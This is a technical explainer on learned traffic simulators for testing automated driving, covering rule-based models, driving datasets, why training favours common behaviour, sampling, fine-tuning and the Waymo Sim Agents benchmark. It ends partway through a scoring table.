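# Learned traffic simulators for testing automated driving, and the limits of training them on one dataset

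## How traffic simulators learn from recorded driving

Automated driving software steers, accelerates and brakes a car in place of a human driver. Developers test it on public roads, on closed tracks and in microscopic traffic simulations, which move each vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian individually. (Macroscopic models treat traffic as a flow with a density and an average speed, so they contain no individual cars for the software to interact with.) Since the late 2010s, researchers have increasingly used models trained on recordings of real traffic to control the simulated road users. Most of these models are trained on a single dataset, which limits the behaviour they can produce.

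The case for simulation rests on the drawbacks of other ways to test automated driving. *Data-driven Traffic Simulation*, a review of the field by Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2023), compares these drawbacks. Testing on public roads is slow and expensive, testers cannot control what happens, and immature software endangers other people. A test track gives control but lacks the unpredictability of real traffic. Volunteers in a driving simulator may drive differently because they know they are being watched. In a traffic simulation, testers can repeat one junction as often as they like without crashes hurting anyone.

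Simulated testing helps only if the other road users respond credibly to the tested car, which is driven by the software under test (papers usually call it the ego vehicle or the AV). Suppose the tested car edges into a roundabout. A real driver coming round might brake, hold speed or swerve. If simulated drivers always brake, the software passes tests that it would fail on the road. If they never brake, it fails because of collisions that a human driver would have prevented. Traffic can look realistic and still be too uniform to expose a fault, and neither realism nor variety guarantees that a simulation result holds on the road.

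### Replay, rules and learned models

The simplest way to move the other road users is to copy their motion from a driving log, a recording of real traffic as positions, headings and speeds over time, usually with a map. In log replay, each road user repeats its recorded motion whatever the tested car does. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024), which presents the nuPlan dataset and simulator, describes this as a near-perfect recreation of the recording that quickly diverges once the tested car acts differently from the log. If the tested car brakes where the human driver did not, the car behind can drive straight into it, causing a collision that is an artefact of the replay.

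Hand-written rules let traffic react. The best-known is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing presented in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* (2000) to reproduce traffic jams on German motorways. It sets a car's acceleration from its own speed *v*, the bumper-to-bumper gap *s* to the vehicle ahead, and the closing speed Δ*v* between the two:

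dv/dt = a [ 1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (G/s)² ]

G = s₀ + vT + v·Δv / (2√(ab))

Here *a* is the car's maximum acceleration, *b* a comfortable braking rate, *v₀* the driver's preferred speed on an empty road, and *G* the driver's desired gap. The 1 in the bracket represents full acceleration from rest. The term (v/v₀)⁴ reduces that acceleration to zero as the car approaches its preferred speed. The braking term, (G/s)², roughly cancels the acceleration when the real gap *s* equals the desired one, and is four times as strong when the real gap is half the desired one. The desired gap is the sum of a minimum distance *s₀* kept even at standstill, a distance *vT* that grows with speed (*T* is the time headway, in seconds), and an allowance for closing speed, which is zero when both vehicles travel at the same speed.

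An online guide, *The Intelligent-Driver Model and its Variants*, gives typical values of 2 metres for the minimum gap *s₀* and 1.5 seconds for the time headway *T*. With these values, a car travelling at 10 m/s behind another at the same speed has a desired gap of 17 metres. If the vehicle ahead is standing still, and the car has a maximum acceleration of 1 m/s² and comfortable braking of 2 m/s², the desired gap rises to about 52 metres. At an actual gap of 30 metres, and with a desired speed of 15 m/s, the car brakes at about 2.2 m/s². The simulator holds that acceleration for a fraction of a second, updates speeds and positions, and recalculates the acceleration.

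The rule is transparent and takes little computation, but it covers little of what drivers do. It responds only to the vehicle directly ahead, so lane changes need a separate rule. The same situation always produces the same acceleration. Its braking term prevents collisions by design, so it cannot simulate an inattentive driver who runs into the back of the tested car. In nuPlan's version, simulated vehicles follow the centre line of their lane, while pedestrians and cyclists repeat their recorded movements because Karnchanachari and colleagues judged them too hard to model.

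A modeller can add some variety by giving every simulated driver different parameter values. Kujanpää, Baimukashev and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Challenges of Data-Driven Simulation of Diverse and Consistent Human Driving Behaviors*. They fitted the IDM separately to each driver and to each site in NGSIM, a US government dataset of vehicle tracks. The individual fits came closer to the recorded speeds, but both versions matched them poorly. A standard machine-learning method that received the gap, the speed and the speed difference also did badly, even on its own training data. The IDM's formula is therefore probably not the only cause of the poor fit, and these three inputs may not be enough to determine what a driver does next. Kujanpää and colleagues add that errors in the NGSIM tracks may account for part of the misfit.

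Replay and rules are still the norm in the widely used platforms SUMO, VISSIM and CARLA, according to a survey by Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*. The alternative is a learned traffic model, usually a neural network, which researchers train on driving logs and then use to move the simulated road users. These models are also called "sim agents".

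### What a learned traffic model does

The model takes a map, the state of the traffic signals and the recent past of every road user, and outputs a probability for each action that each road user might take next. *Noise-Aware Generative Microscopic Traffic Simulation* (Jayawardana, Tang and colleagues, 2025) writes this as a conditional distribution, q(oₜ | map, signals, earlier observations), where oₜ holds the positions and headings of all vehicles at time *t*.

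1. The simulator loads the map and, typically, one second of recorded motion.
2. The model computes the probabilities of the next movement for each road user.
3. The simulator draws one movement per road user at random from those probabilities. The driving software under test chooses the movement of the tested car.
4. All of them move, and their new positions become part of the recent past.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the scene ends, often after eight seconds.

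One such run is a rollout. Because step 3 involves chance, a second rollout from the same start can turn out differently.

The feedback in step 4 makes this a closed loop, because each action changes what follows. In an open-loop test, the tester scores the predictions of the model or driving software against a fixed recording, and the predictions never influence the scene. The two kinds of test can rank the same systems in opposite order. Karnchanachari and colleagues scored several driving programs from 0 to 1 in both. In open loop, a neural network trained to imitate human drivers scored 0.90, against 0.30 for a simple program based on the IDM. In closed loop, the IDM program led by 0.73 to 0.68 with replayed traffic and by 0.76 to 0.67 with reactive traffic. The reactive traffic also followed the IDM, which may have favoured the IDM program, but that would not explain its lead with replayed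 traffic.

Many current models are designed like language models. A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far. SMART, the model that Jayawardana and colleagues adapted, has a vocabulary of 512 motion tokens, each a small shift in position and heading. It takes as input one second of a vehicle's past and its surroundings, assigns a probability to every token, samples one, and repeats the process from the resulting position. Training raises the probability of the token that matches what the recorded driver did.

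*DriveSceneGen* (Sun, Gu and colleagues, 2023) generates driving scenes with a diffusion model. During training, random noise is added to a scene encoded as an image, in small steps until only noise is left, and a network learns to estimate the noise at each step. The trained network then creates a new scene by starting from fresh noise and removing it step by step. *DriveSceneGen* uses this method for the starting scene, including lanes, vehicle positions and speeds, and a separate prediction model generates the subsequent motion. Other researchers apply diffusion to the motion itself. Diffusion also allows guidance, meaning that a user can steer the result as the noise is removed, for instance towards paths that obey a stated traffic rule.

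Earlier systems used other methods. In 2018 Bhattacharyya and colleagues trained simulated drivers on NGSIM by adversarial imitation, in which one network drives, a second learns to distinguish its driving from the human recordings, and the first learns to produce driving that the second mistakes for human. SimNet (2021) predicted the recorded action directly and used a separate network to generate starting positions. TrafficSim (2021) drew one hidden random variable for a whole scene and decoded it into a joint future for all vehicles, so that their paths were consistent with one another. Guo, Jing and colleagues (2023) write in *Long-term Microscopic Traffic Simulation with History-Masked Multi-agent Imitation Learning* that such simulators work over short periods but not long ones, mainly because of covariate shift, the mismatch between the situations in the training data and those the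 model's own actions create.

On motorway data from Nashville, Jayawardana and colleagues compared SMART, a learned model, with the rule-based IDM, which they had calibrated to the same road. They measured the average distance between the recorded path and the closest simulated one. The IDM scored 4.06, hardly better than the 4.22 of a baseline in which each vehicle keeps its speed. SMART scored 2.01 with ordinary training and 1.34 with the best variant. Part of this lead comes from the measure, which favours a model that can produce several different paths over a rule that always produces the same one. Even so, the gap is wide for a motorway, where driving is mostly following the car ahead and the IDM should be at its best.

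### The recordings

A learned traffic model learns about traffic only from its dataset, a collection of logs. Cars fitted with sensors recorded two of the most used datasets, the Waymo Open Motion Dataset (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021, *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*) and the motion forecasting part of Argoverse 2 (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023, *Argoverse 2*). Cameras on roadside poles recorded I-24 MOTION. Jayawardana and colleagues cut a portion of those recordings into clips called I24-MSD, the version described in the table.

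| Dataset | Amount | Places | Clip length | How recorded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGSIM | Thousands of drivers, at 0.1 s steps | Four US sites: US 101, I-80, Lankershim Boulevard, Peachtree Street | One track per vehicle | Video, with tracks extracted afterwards | Kujanpää and colleagues |
| Waymo Open Motion | 574 h | Six US cities | 20 s, cut to 9.1 s | Sensors on cars | Ettinger and colleagues |
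| nuPlan | 1,282 h | Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh, Singapore | Drives on set routes, with tagged scenarios | Lidar and cameras on manually driven cars | Karnchanachari and colleagues |
| Argoverse 2 | 763 h | Austin, Detroit, Miami, Palo Alto, Pittsburgh, Washington, D.C. | 11 s | Sensors on a self-driving fleet | Wilson and colleagues |
| I-24 MOTION (I24-MSD) | 40 h over 10 days | Four miles of Interstate 24 in Nashville | 9 s by default | Cameras on poles | Jayawardana and colleagues |

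The hours are not directly comparable. A car records only what its sensors pick up around it, while the cameras on the Nashville poles record all the westbound traffic they catch on four miles of motorway. The 40 hours from Nashville yield 3.29 million tracks, compared with 7.64 million from Waymo's 574 hours. Counts of training examples can also mislead, because the examples can overlap. *MotionLM* (2023), which treats motion forecasting as language modelling, uses 1.1 million nine-second windows from the Waymo data. These come from about 103,000 recordings of 20 seconds, each long enough for only two windows that do not overlap.

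The most obvious limit of a driving dataset is geographic. Wilson and colleagues note that Miami has 15 times as many motorcycles and mopeds as Detroit, and that pedestrians' habits may also differ between cities. Karnchanachari and colleagues list local driving conditions in the four cities of their nuPlan dataset: double parking in Boston, an unwritten rule about who goes first on left turns in Pittsburgh, crowds at casino entrances in Las Vegas, and left-hand traffic in Singapore. A dataset recorded elsewhere may contain no examples of the Pittsburgh left turn. Coverage within each city is also partial, because the nuPlan drivers followed known routes that had been mapped beforehand.

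Weather and season vary in some datasets and hardly at all in others. Argoverse 2 spans conditions from snow to sunshine. nuPlan leaves out heavy rain and night because both would have degraded the automatic labelling, and the Nashville clips come from ten days. However, Argoverse 2's motion records consist of positions, headings, velocities, object categories and a map. If a model is trained on these alone, its data shows that some drivers were slow and kept their distance, but not that there was snow on the road.

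Most recorded driving is uneventful, so the makers of the Waymo and Argoverse 2 datasets searched much larger stores of driving for interesting moments. Ettinger and colleagues wrote database queries for merges, lane changes, unprotected turns, close encounters, hard accelerations and interactions with pedestrians or cyclists. This gives a model far more interactions to learn from than random sampling would, but events occur in the dataset at different rates than on the road, and an event that no query describes is included only by chance. Chen and colleagues warn that safety-critical events may be missing from the training data altogether, and that a model with no examples of them may behave abnormally.

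A clip of nine or eleven seconds can show a turn or a merge, but not a jam building up, a driver growing impatient behind a slow lorry, or whether someone who cuts in once does so habitually. The Nashville cameras recorded for hours, but I24-MSD provides the recordings by default as nine-second clips so that existing models can use them.

Car-mounted sensors also miss whatever is out of range or behind something else. The Waymo data flag each moment when an object's state is missing for these reasons. If a driver brakes for a child hidden from the recording car by a parked van, the log contains the braking but not the child, so a model can only treat the braking as random.

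Even visible road users appear in the log as estimates. Waymo and nuPlan label their recordings offline, with software that can use later frames to correct earlier ones, so their tracks are cleaner than those from a car's live perception. Tracks from the pole cameras are less clean. Jayawardana and colleagues found vehicles that overlapped, left the road or moved in impossible ways, and tracks that broke off. They deleted one of any two vehicles that came within one vehicle length of each other, which is a sensible way to remove false collisions but may also remove real near misses. nuPlan infers its traffic lights from motion and labels a light green if vehicles are crossing under its control, so a driver who runs a red light could in principle cause it to be labelled green. Label errors also affect the trained simulator. The variant of SMART that cut the distance error by a third did so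 with a training method that allows for some of the recorded labels being wrong.

### Three kinds of variety

Within-scene diversity is how much repeated rollouts of the same scene differ. Recordings are a poor guide to it because, as Sun and colleagues point out, countless futures could follow from one starting scene, and a recording holds only the one that happened. A model has to infer the others from similar scenes elsewhere in the data.

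Coverage is the share of situations and behaviours found on real roads that a simulator can produce. A model that produced fifty different timings for a car yielding at a junction, but never a motorcycle threading between lanes, would have high within-scene diversity but low coverage.

Simulators usually start rollouts from moments in recorded logs, so a large dataset supplies many different starting scenes, even under log replay, where each scene has exactly one future. Generators such as DriveSceneGen add new starting scenes, but they learn what a plausible scene looks like from the same logs.

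Chen and colleagues conclude in their review that learned models can generate a wider array of driving behaviours than rules can. They offer this as a general judgement, not an experimental result. The advantage is clearest for within-scene diversity, because rules like the IDM always respond to a situation in the same way. A learned model can lose much of this advantage through mode collapse, in which it produces a few typical outputs and drops the rest. Chen and colleagues warn of this problem and consider adversarial training especially prone to it. They also warn that learned simulators rely heavily on the collected dataset, which makes their scenarios hard to edit or extend. Drawing more rollouts from the same model does not remove this limit on coverage.

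## Why training on a log favours common behaviour

A behaviour that real drivers show only occasionally can disappear from simulated traffic at several points. The dataset may contain no example of it, or training may leave its probability too low. The simulator may discard it when sampling the next movement, and later fine-tuning may suppress it. The remedy depends on the cause. More recordings can fill a gap in the dataset, but they do not help if the simulator discards every unlikely movement.

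### Events missing from the log

Suppose an event occurs on average *r* times per hour of driving, and each occurrence is independent of the others. The chance that a log of *T* hours contains at least one example is then

P(at least one) = 1 − exp(−rT)

An event that occurs once in 10,000 hours has about a 12% chance of appearing in nuPlan's 1,282 hours (*rT* = 0.128). Pooling nuPlan with the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and Argoverse 2 gives 2,619 hours and raises the chance to 23%. A 95% chance requires about 30,000 hours.

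| Event occurs once in | Expected examples in 1,282 hours | Chance of no example |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 12.8 | below 0.001% |
| 1,000 hours | 1.3 | 28% |
| 10,000 hours | 0.13 | 88% |
| 100,000 hours | 0.013 | 99% |

A handful of examples is little better than none. Where the expected number is 12.8, chance typically shifts the count by three or four, an error of about 28% in the event's estimated frequency. The model must also learn from these few examples at which junctions, at what speeds and in what traffic the event happens. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) analyses the extreme case, crashes, using Fisher information, which measures how precisely data determine an unknown quantity. It finds that learning from crashes alone is statistically inefficient. Near misses are much more frequent and make the estimates more precise.

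The formula wrongly treats the recorded hours as a random sample of all driving. nuPlan contains no night driving, so an event that happens only at night has a rate of zero in it, however large the dataset grows. Karnchanachari and colleagues also told their drivers to drive naturally and safely, so the recording car seldom does anything risky, although the cars around it may. The Waymo and Argoverse 2 datasets were built by searching for interesting moments, which makes the targeted events more common in them than in ordinary driving.

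### What the training loss rewards

Most learned traffic models start with behaviour cloning, which means training a model to reproduce the recorded action in the recorded situation. Hwang, Om and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-ERD*, write the quantity that training minimises, the loss, as

L(θ) = − average over the log of Σₜ ln p_θ(sₜ₊₁ | Hₜ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, *Hₜ* for the map and the recorded past up to time *t*, and *sₜ₊₁* for what the road users did next. A step adds nothing to the loss if the model gave the recorded outcome a probability of 1. It adds 0.69 nats if the probability was 0.5, and 4.6 nats if it was 0.01. *SMART* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) uses the same loss, with motion tokens as the outcomes.

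This loss itself favours predicting rare behaviour at its recorded frequency. Suppose 95% of recorded drivers at a junction go straight on and 5% turn. A model that assigns the turn a probability *q* has an average loss of −0.95 ln(1 − q) − 0.05 ln q, which is lowest at exactly *q* = 0.05. At *q* = 0 the loss is infinite, because the model gives zero probability to turns that were recorded. A sufficiently flexible model, with enough data and thorough training, therefore reproduces the turn in the right proportion. When simulated traffic is too narrow, the cause must be the data, the model's capacity, how the simulator samples from the model, or fine-tuning.

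The argument applies only to models that output probabilities. For continuous actions such as steering angles, Rahmani and colleagues note that developers typically use the mean squared error instead. The single prediction that minimises this error is the average of what drivers did. At this junction, the average is a path that nobody drives, one twentieth of the way from straight on to the turn.

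Even with the right loss, training does little to correct errors in rare behaviour. Suppose drivers do something once in 10,000 times and the model gives it a probability of one in a million. The rare cases add 0.0001 × ln 100, or slightly under 0.0005 nats, to the average loss, but the model recovers about 0.0001 of that by assigning the freed probability to common behaviour. Predicting 52% for a choice that drivers make 50% of the time adds 0.0008 nats, about twice the net increase from the hundredfold error. Limited parameters and training time therefore go mainly to predicting common choices. A developer who watches only the average loss would hardly notice the rare-behaviour error, since variation between training runs can easily hide it.

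The form of a model's output can also limit which behaviour it reproduces. Suppose 95% of drivers continue at 0 degrees and 5% turn to 90, and a model describes the direction a driver will take with a single bell curve. The curve that minimises the loss has its centre at 4.5 degrees and a standard deviation of about 20. It puts much of its probability on headings that no driver chose, and the real turn is more than four standard deviations from the centre, so the model almost never produces it. Wu and colleagues avoid this by predicting a separate probability for every token, which lets the model represent two distinct options with nothing in between.

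### The curse of rarity

In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) named the problem of weak signals from rare events and stated a theorem about it. They argue that safety-critical events are so infrequent, and driving involves so many variables, that most data contain very little information about these events. They attribute the difficulty to the rarity itself rather than to the long-tailed shape of the distribution, which other researchers usually blame.

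The theorem concerns the gradient, the direction in which training should change the parameters. Training estimates it by averaging over a batch of examples. Call the ordinary examples A and the rare, critical ones B, and assume that the ordinary examples contribute nothing to the gradient on average. An estimate from all the examples and an estimate from B alone then agree on average, but differ in how much they fluctuate:

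variance (all examples) ≥ 10^R × variance (B only), where R = −log₁₀ P(B)

If B makes up one example in 10,000, *R* is 4 and the estimate from all the data has at least 10,000 times the variance. Liu and Feng describe this as exponential growth with rarity, and *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) repeats the description. This is correct only because *R* is a logarithm. In terms of the event's probability, the factor is 1/P(B).

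The inequality also requires the squared gradient to be independent of whether an example is critical. Liu and Feng expect that to hold roughly at the start of training, when the parameters are still random. They add that neither condition has to hold exactly in practice.

The theorem is plausible for an algorithm that is learning to avoid crashes. Uneventful driving contains almost no information about how to escape a collision, so it adds mostly noise. But a traffic model trained by behaviour cloning mostly has to learn ordinary driving. Early in training, the ordinary examples push the parameters strongly in a consistent direction, so the assumption that their effects average to zero fails.

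Once the model has fitted common behaviour, that assumption becomes reasonable, but the other no longer holds. In the earlier example, the behaviour occurs once in 10,000 times and the model gives it a probability of one in a million. In a token model, the gradient on the score of that behaviour is close to −1 whenever the behaviour occurs and one millionth whenever it does not. The rare examples therefore supply practically all of the squared gradient, the ordinary ones add almost no noise, and the factor of 10,000 shrinks to about 1. The model still needs enough examples of the behaviour. This calculation treats one output in isolation, but a real network uses the same parameters for many behaviours. Ordinary examples therefore do add some noise, and the true penalty probably lies between 1 and 10,000.

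So the broader claim that logs contain little information about critical events applies to traffic models, even though the theorem does not apply directly. Liu and Feng themselves apply this claim to simulation, warning that inaccurate simulated drivers can make an automated car look safer or more dangerous than it is.

*Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023) describes NeuralNDE, a traffic model trained on roadside recordings of a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Its behaviour network reproduced normal driving well, but the simulated vehicles crashed unrealistically often, which Yan and colleagues attribute to training data that came overwhelmingly from normal situations. A likely reason is that the log contains few of the last-moment corrections drivers make to avoid a collision, while a small error in position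 is enough to cause one.

Yan and colleagues corrected this with information from outside the recorded tracks. They added a network that steers vehicles out of conflicts, let a share of conflicts go ahead anyway, and tuned that share to crash statistics from police reports. In about 15,000 simulated hours, the model had 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometres, against 1.21 at the real roundabout. Because they tuned the model to the crash rate, this agreement shows successful calibration more than prediction. The match on near misses, which they do not name among the tuning targets, is better evidence that the simulated behaviour is right. The site was also favourable for learning about crashes, because its crash rate per kilometre is roughly 200 times the average for human drivers that Yan and colleagues quote.

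Liu and Feng's first remedy is to train only on the critical examples. In an earlier version of their paper, they cautioned that crashes alone are not enough (Liu and Feng, 2022). The critical set also needs near misses that the car escaped, because training depends on comparing what went wrong with what went right. Any such selection makes these events more common in the training data, so a traffic model trained on it would produce them too often unless the developer corrected for this.

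### Drawing the rollouts

Even if a model's probabilities are perfectly accurate, a tester sees only a limited number of rollouts. The probability that a behaviour with probability *p* never appears in *n* independent rollouts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Entrants to the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public benchmark for learned traffic models, submit 32 rollouts of each scene. A behaviour with 5% probability has a 19% chance of being missing from all 32, and one with 1% probability has a 72% chance. For a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, a tester needs 59 rollouts in the first case and 299 in the second.

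For a behaviour with a probability of one in 10,000, the number of rollouts needed is about 30,000. Hwang and colleagues report that their simulator takes 2.1 seconds to produce an eight-second rollout on one graphics processor. Run one after another, 30,000 rollouts of a single scene would take about 17 hours. That is practical for a few chosen scenes but not for a whole dataset.

Running more rollouts cannot produce a rare behaviour that top-*k* sampling has removed. This method keeps only the *k* most probable tokens at each step and sets the probability of the rest to zero. Suppose 95% of drivers go straight on and 5% turn. If the vocabulary has one token for the turn but splits going straight equally among five tokens for slightly different speeds, each of those five has a probability of 19%. With *k* = 5, the simulator keeps the five speeds and never turns. Whether a rare behaviour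 can be sampled therefore depends partly on how finely the vocabulary divides the common one.

Developers have good reason to cut off the tail, because even a small chance of error at each step affects most rollouts. With half-second tokens, an eight-second rollout takes 16 draws per road user, or 480 for a scene with 30 of them. If 1% of the model's probability at each step falls on implausible movements, more than 99% of these rollouts will contain at least one. The model then predicts the other road users' next steps from a past that includes that movement. Top-k sampling removes most of these errors, but it ranks tokens by probability alone, so it does not distinguish errors from rare manoeuvres.

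### Fixed motion vocabularies

A token model can only choose movements that are in its vocabulary. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) describes model-driven and data-driven vocabularies. A model-driven vocabulary is built by dividing acceleration and steering into even steps and calculating the resulting motion, while a data-driven one is taken from recordings. The even steps cover the possible movements uniformly. A data-driven vocabulary has limited coverage and depends heavily on the quality of the data.

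SMART's vocabulary is data-driven. Wu and colleagues cut every recorded path into half-second pieces and used a clustering method called k-disks to select representative ones. The model has to approximate any other movement with the nearest of these pieces. Hwang and colleagues think this limits how diverse such a model's behaviour can be. *TrajTok* (2025) compares k-disks with a vocabulary designed for better coverage and symmetry, and finds that the new one is also less sensitive to noise in the recordings. Symmetry matters because a log may contain a sharp swerve to the right but no matching swerve to the left.

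A larger token vocabulary gives finer resolution but also a longer tail, as *Trajeglish* (Philion, Peng and Fidler, 2023) points out. Many of the added tokens occur only a few times in the training data, so the model has few examples from which to learn when to use each one.

The vocabulary is probably a smaller obstacle than it seems. It restricts only half-second pieces of motion, and 16 pieces in a row can form an enormous number of paths. A model could assemble a U-turn from ordinary turning pieces even if the log contained no U-turn. A skid or a violent emergency stop is harder, because the individual pieces may be missing. Hwang and colleagues' measurements support the view that the vocabulary has only a modest effect, since TrajTok's rollouts were slightly less diverse than SMART's even though its vocabulary had better coverage.

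### Covariate shift

Covariate shift arises because behaviour cloning trains the model to predict the next step from a recorded past, while in a rollout the model predicts from a past it has partly generated itself. If a simulated car drifts 30 centimetres too far to the left, its position may be rare in the log, so the model's next prediction is less reliable and may take the car further off course.

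Errors accumulate faster than the rollout lengthens. Suppose a car has a 1% chance at each half-second step of leaving the situations the model knows, and never returns to them. In an eight-second rollout, it spends on average 1.3 of its 16 steps in unfamiliar situations. In a sixteen-second rollout, it spends 4.8 of 32, nearly four times as many. This example is pessimistic because real models do recover from some errors, but it explains why a model can look convincing for a few seconds and fail over a minute.

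A learned simulator will probably perform worst on rare manoeuvres. The log may show thousands of drivers returning to the middle of the lane on a straight road. But if it contains only three U-turns, probably none of them shows a driver correcting a turn that started slightly too wide. A simulated car that makes this mistake may hit the kerb, or abandon the turn for a more common movement.

Covariate shift can also make simulated traffic seem more varied. Rollouts that drift off course in different directions differ from one another, which raises measured within-scene diversity. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own measure. A simulator that drifts badly can therefore seem more diverse than a good one.

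Wu and colleagues counter the shift by adding noise during training. They sometimes replace the token that best matches the recorded movement with a near neighbour, then look for the token that leads from the displaced position back towards the recorded path. The model is therefore trained on small errors along with their corrections. Adding noise may not be enough. Karnchanachari and colleagues report that neither data augmentation nor closed-loop training closed the gap for learned planners in nuPlan's closed-loop tests of driving programs. Many developers of traffic models now add a second stage of training, in which the model learns from its own rollouts.

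### Fine-tuning that concentrates on the common case

The second stage needs something to judge the rollouts against, and the recording is the obvious choice. Suppose a rollout earns a reward of 1 if it matches what the recorded driver did and 0 otherwise. At the junction where 5% of drivers turn, a model that turns 5% of the time matches the log in 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of cases. A model that never turns matches it in 95%. Training for this reward therefore teaches the model never to turn, even though it had already learned the correct turn rate.

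Actual methods are less crude. Hwang and colleagues describe one that generates many rollouts, keeps those closest to the recorded path and trains on them as if they were demonstrations. Where the recorded driver turned, this filter favours turns, so it doesn't necessarily eliminate them. But it can keep a turn only if the model produced one. The calculation for 32 rollouts shows how often a behaviour with a 5% probability fails to appear. Other methods use the benchmark's realism score directly as the reward. That score gives some credit for spread around the recorded path, but it still compares every rollout with a single recorded future.

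*RIFT* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) identifies a related problem in fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards. Earlier methods usually compute the loss only for the action taken or the best path, not for the other paths the model proposed. RIFT scores every candidate path relative to the group average, so that training retains several plausible options. The simulator still executes the highest-scoring candidate, so the model can retain alternatives that do not appear in the simulated traffic.

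Another approach is to compare the whole distribution of rollouts with the distribution of recorded behaviour. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and has a different value depending on which one comes first:

Forward KL = Σ data × ln(data / model)

Reverse KL = Σ model × ln(model / data)

Each sum is over the possible behaviours, which here are going straight on and turning. With 5% turns in the data, the two measures penalise a model that turns too rarely as follows.

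| Model's probability of turning | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.041 | 0.025 |
| 0.01% | 0.262 | 0.051 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.051 |

Forward KL weights each behaviour by its frequency in the data, so the penalty for omitting one has no upper limit. The behaviour-cloning loss equals forward KL plus a constant that does not depend on the model. Reverse KL weights each behaviour by how often the model produces it, and the penalty for a model that never turns is only 0.051 nats. Researchers call reverse KL mode-seeking because a model trained with it tends to fit the largest modes, or peaks, of the data and neglect the small ones.

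Reverse KL has the advantage of strongly penalising behaviour that is absent from the log. Suppose the model gives 5% of its probability to mounting the pavement, which no recorded driver did, and distributes the rest correctly. Forward KL is then only 0.051 nats, while reverse KL is infinite. A developer who wants to stop simulated cars from leaving the road or driving through one another therefore has good reason to choose reverse KL.

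Both measures are lowest when the model matches the data exactly, so reverse KL does not reward dropping the turn either. But turns can still be lost when the model and its training are imperfect. Hwang and colleagues point out that a behaviour the model rarely generates contributes little to the reverse measure, which is averaged over the model's own rollouts. Once turns become very rare in those rollouts, training gets almost no signal that they are missing.

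### Raising the probability of rare behaviour

To counter this, Hwang and colleagues add a reward for entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability. They show that this is equivalent to using ordinary reverse KL against a flattened version of the data. The flattening, called tempering, raises every probability to a power β between 0 and 1, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If the entropy reward has weight γ, then β = 1/(1 + γ).

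At the example junction, γ = 1 gives β = 0.5. The square roots of 0.95 and 0.05 are 0.975 and 0.224. Dividing each by their sum gives 81% and 19%, so the turn becomes almost four times as frequent. Hwang and colleagues use a much milder β = 0.99, which would raise the turn in this example only from 5% to 5.1%. But they temper the probability of an entire sequence of movements. Common and rare sequences differ in probability much more than the options in a single choice, so the effect is larger. Tempering recovered most of the diversity their model had lost in fine-tuning.

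Tempering helps find faults because a tester sees more turns in the same number of rollouts. But it deliberately makes the traffic unrealistic, so anyone estimating a crash rate has to correct for the distortion, for instance by counting each turn as 0.27 of a turn (5% divided by 19%, using unrounded figures) and each straight path as 1.17. This is easy with two behaviours, but Liu and Feng warn that such importance weights can fluctuate wildly in complex scenes, where many variables each contribute a factor.

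Tempering amplifies errors in the log even more than real behaviour, because it multiplies the share of rarer paths by more, whatever makes them rare. Suppose that 0.1% of the recorded paths are tracking glitches, in which a car seems to jump sideways, and that turns still make up 5%. With β = 0.5, turns rise to 18%, between three and four times their true share, while glitches rise to 2.6%, or 26 times their recorded share.

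No choice of β can recover a behaviour that has zero probability in the data, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. Token models like SMART assign at least a tiny probability to every token, and tempering raises those tiny probabilities too, but nothing in the log distinguishes an unrecorded manoeuvre that real drivers perform from a movement that no driver would make. Hwang and colleagues' method uses the model from the first stage of training in place of the data, so it cannot recover a behaviour that the first stage failed to learn either. Reweighting recordings from Las Vegas alone will not produce Pittsburgh's custom for left turns. That takes recordings from Pittsburgh, a hand-written rule, or a method that searches beyond the log, such as adversarial generation or self-play.

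## What benchmark scores show about realism and variety

Developers of learned traffic models mostly compare realism on the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge (WOSAC), which opened in March 2023. Its realism score runs from 0 to 1 and uses a model's rollouts to estimate how probable the recorded behaviour is. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, describe the aim as matching the distribution of real traffic, so that each kind of behaviour occurs as often in simulation as it does in reality. They explain that simpler measures fail because a model can bring its collision rate to zero by leaving every vehicle parked, and because measuring distance from the recorded path penalises a simulated driver for any other reasonable choice.

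### How the score works

Waymo supplies about 44,500 test scenes, each with a map and one second of recorded motion. The entrant's model simulates the next eight seconds of each scene 32 times, in steps of a tenth of a second, for up to 128 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. Waymo keeps the recording of those eight seconds secret. Entrants upload only the simulated positions and headings.

The simulation has to run in closed loop, and the tested car needs a separate model from the one that moves the other road users, so a developer could replace the tested car's model with real driving software. But in the benchmark, the entrant also controls the tested car and earns points for making it imitate the recorded driver. The score therefore doesn't measure how the traffic would respond to software that drives unlike a human.

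A scoring program then calculates a set of features for each road user. The 2023 and 2024 versions used nine features in three groups: movement, interaction with others, and position on the map. According to Waymo's rules page, *Sim Agents*, the 2025 version added a tenth, for running red lights. *Advancing Multi-Agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Pei, Shi and Shen, 2025) lists the 2025 weights and the results for SMART, the token model described earlier. Multiplying each weight by the matching result and adding the products gives SMART's overall score of 0.7814.

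| Feature | Group | Weight | SMART's result | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Movement | 0.05 | 0.3719 | 0.0186 |
| Acceleration | Movement | 0.05 | 0.3984 | 0.0199 |
| Turning speed | Movement | 0.05 | 0.5156 | 0.0258 |
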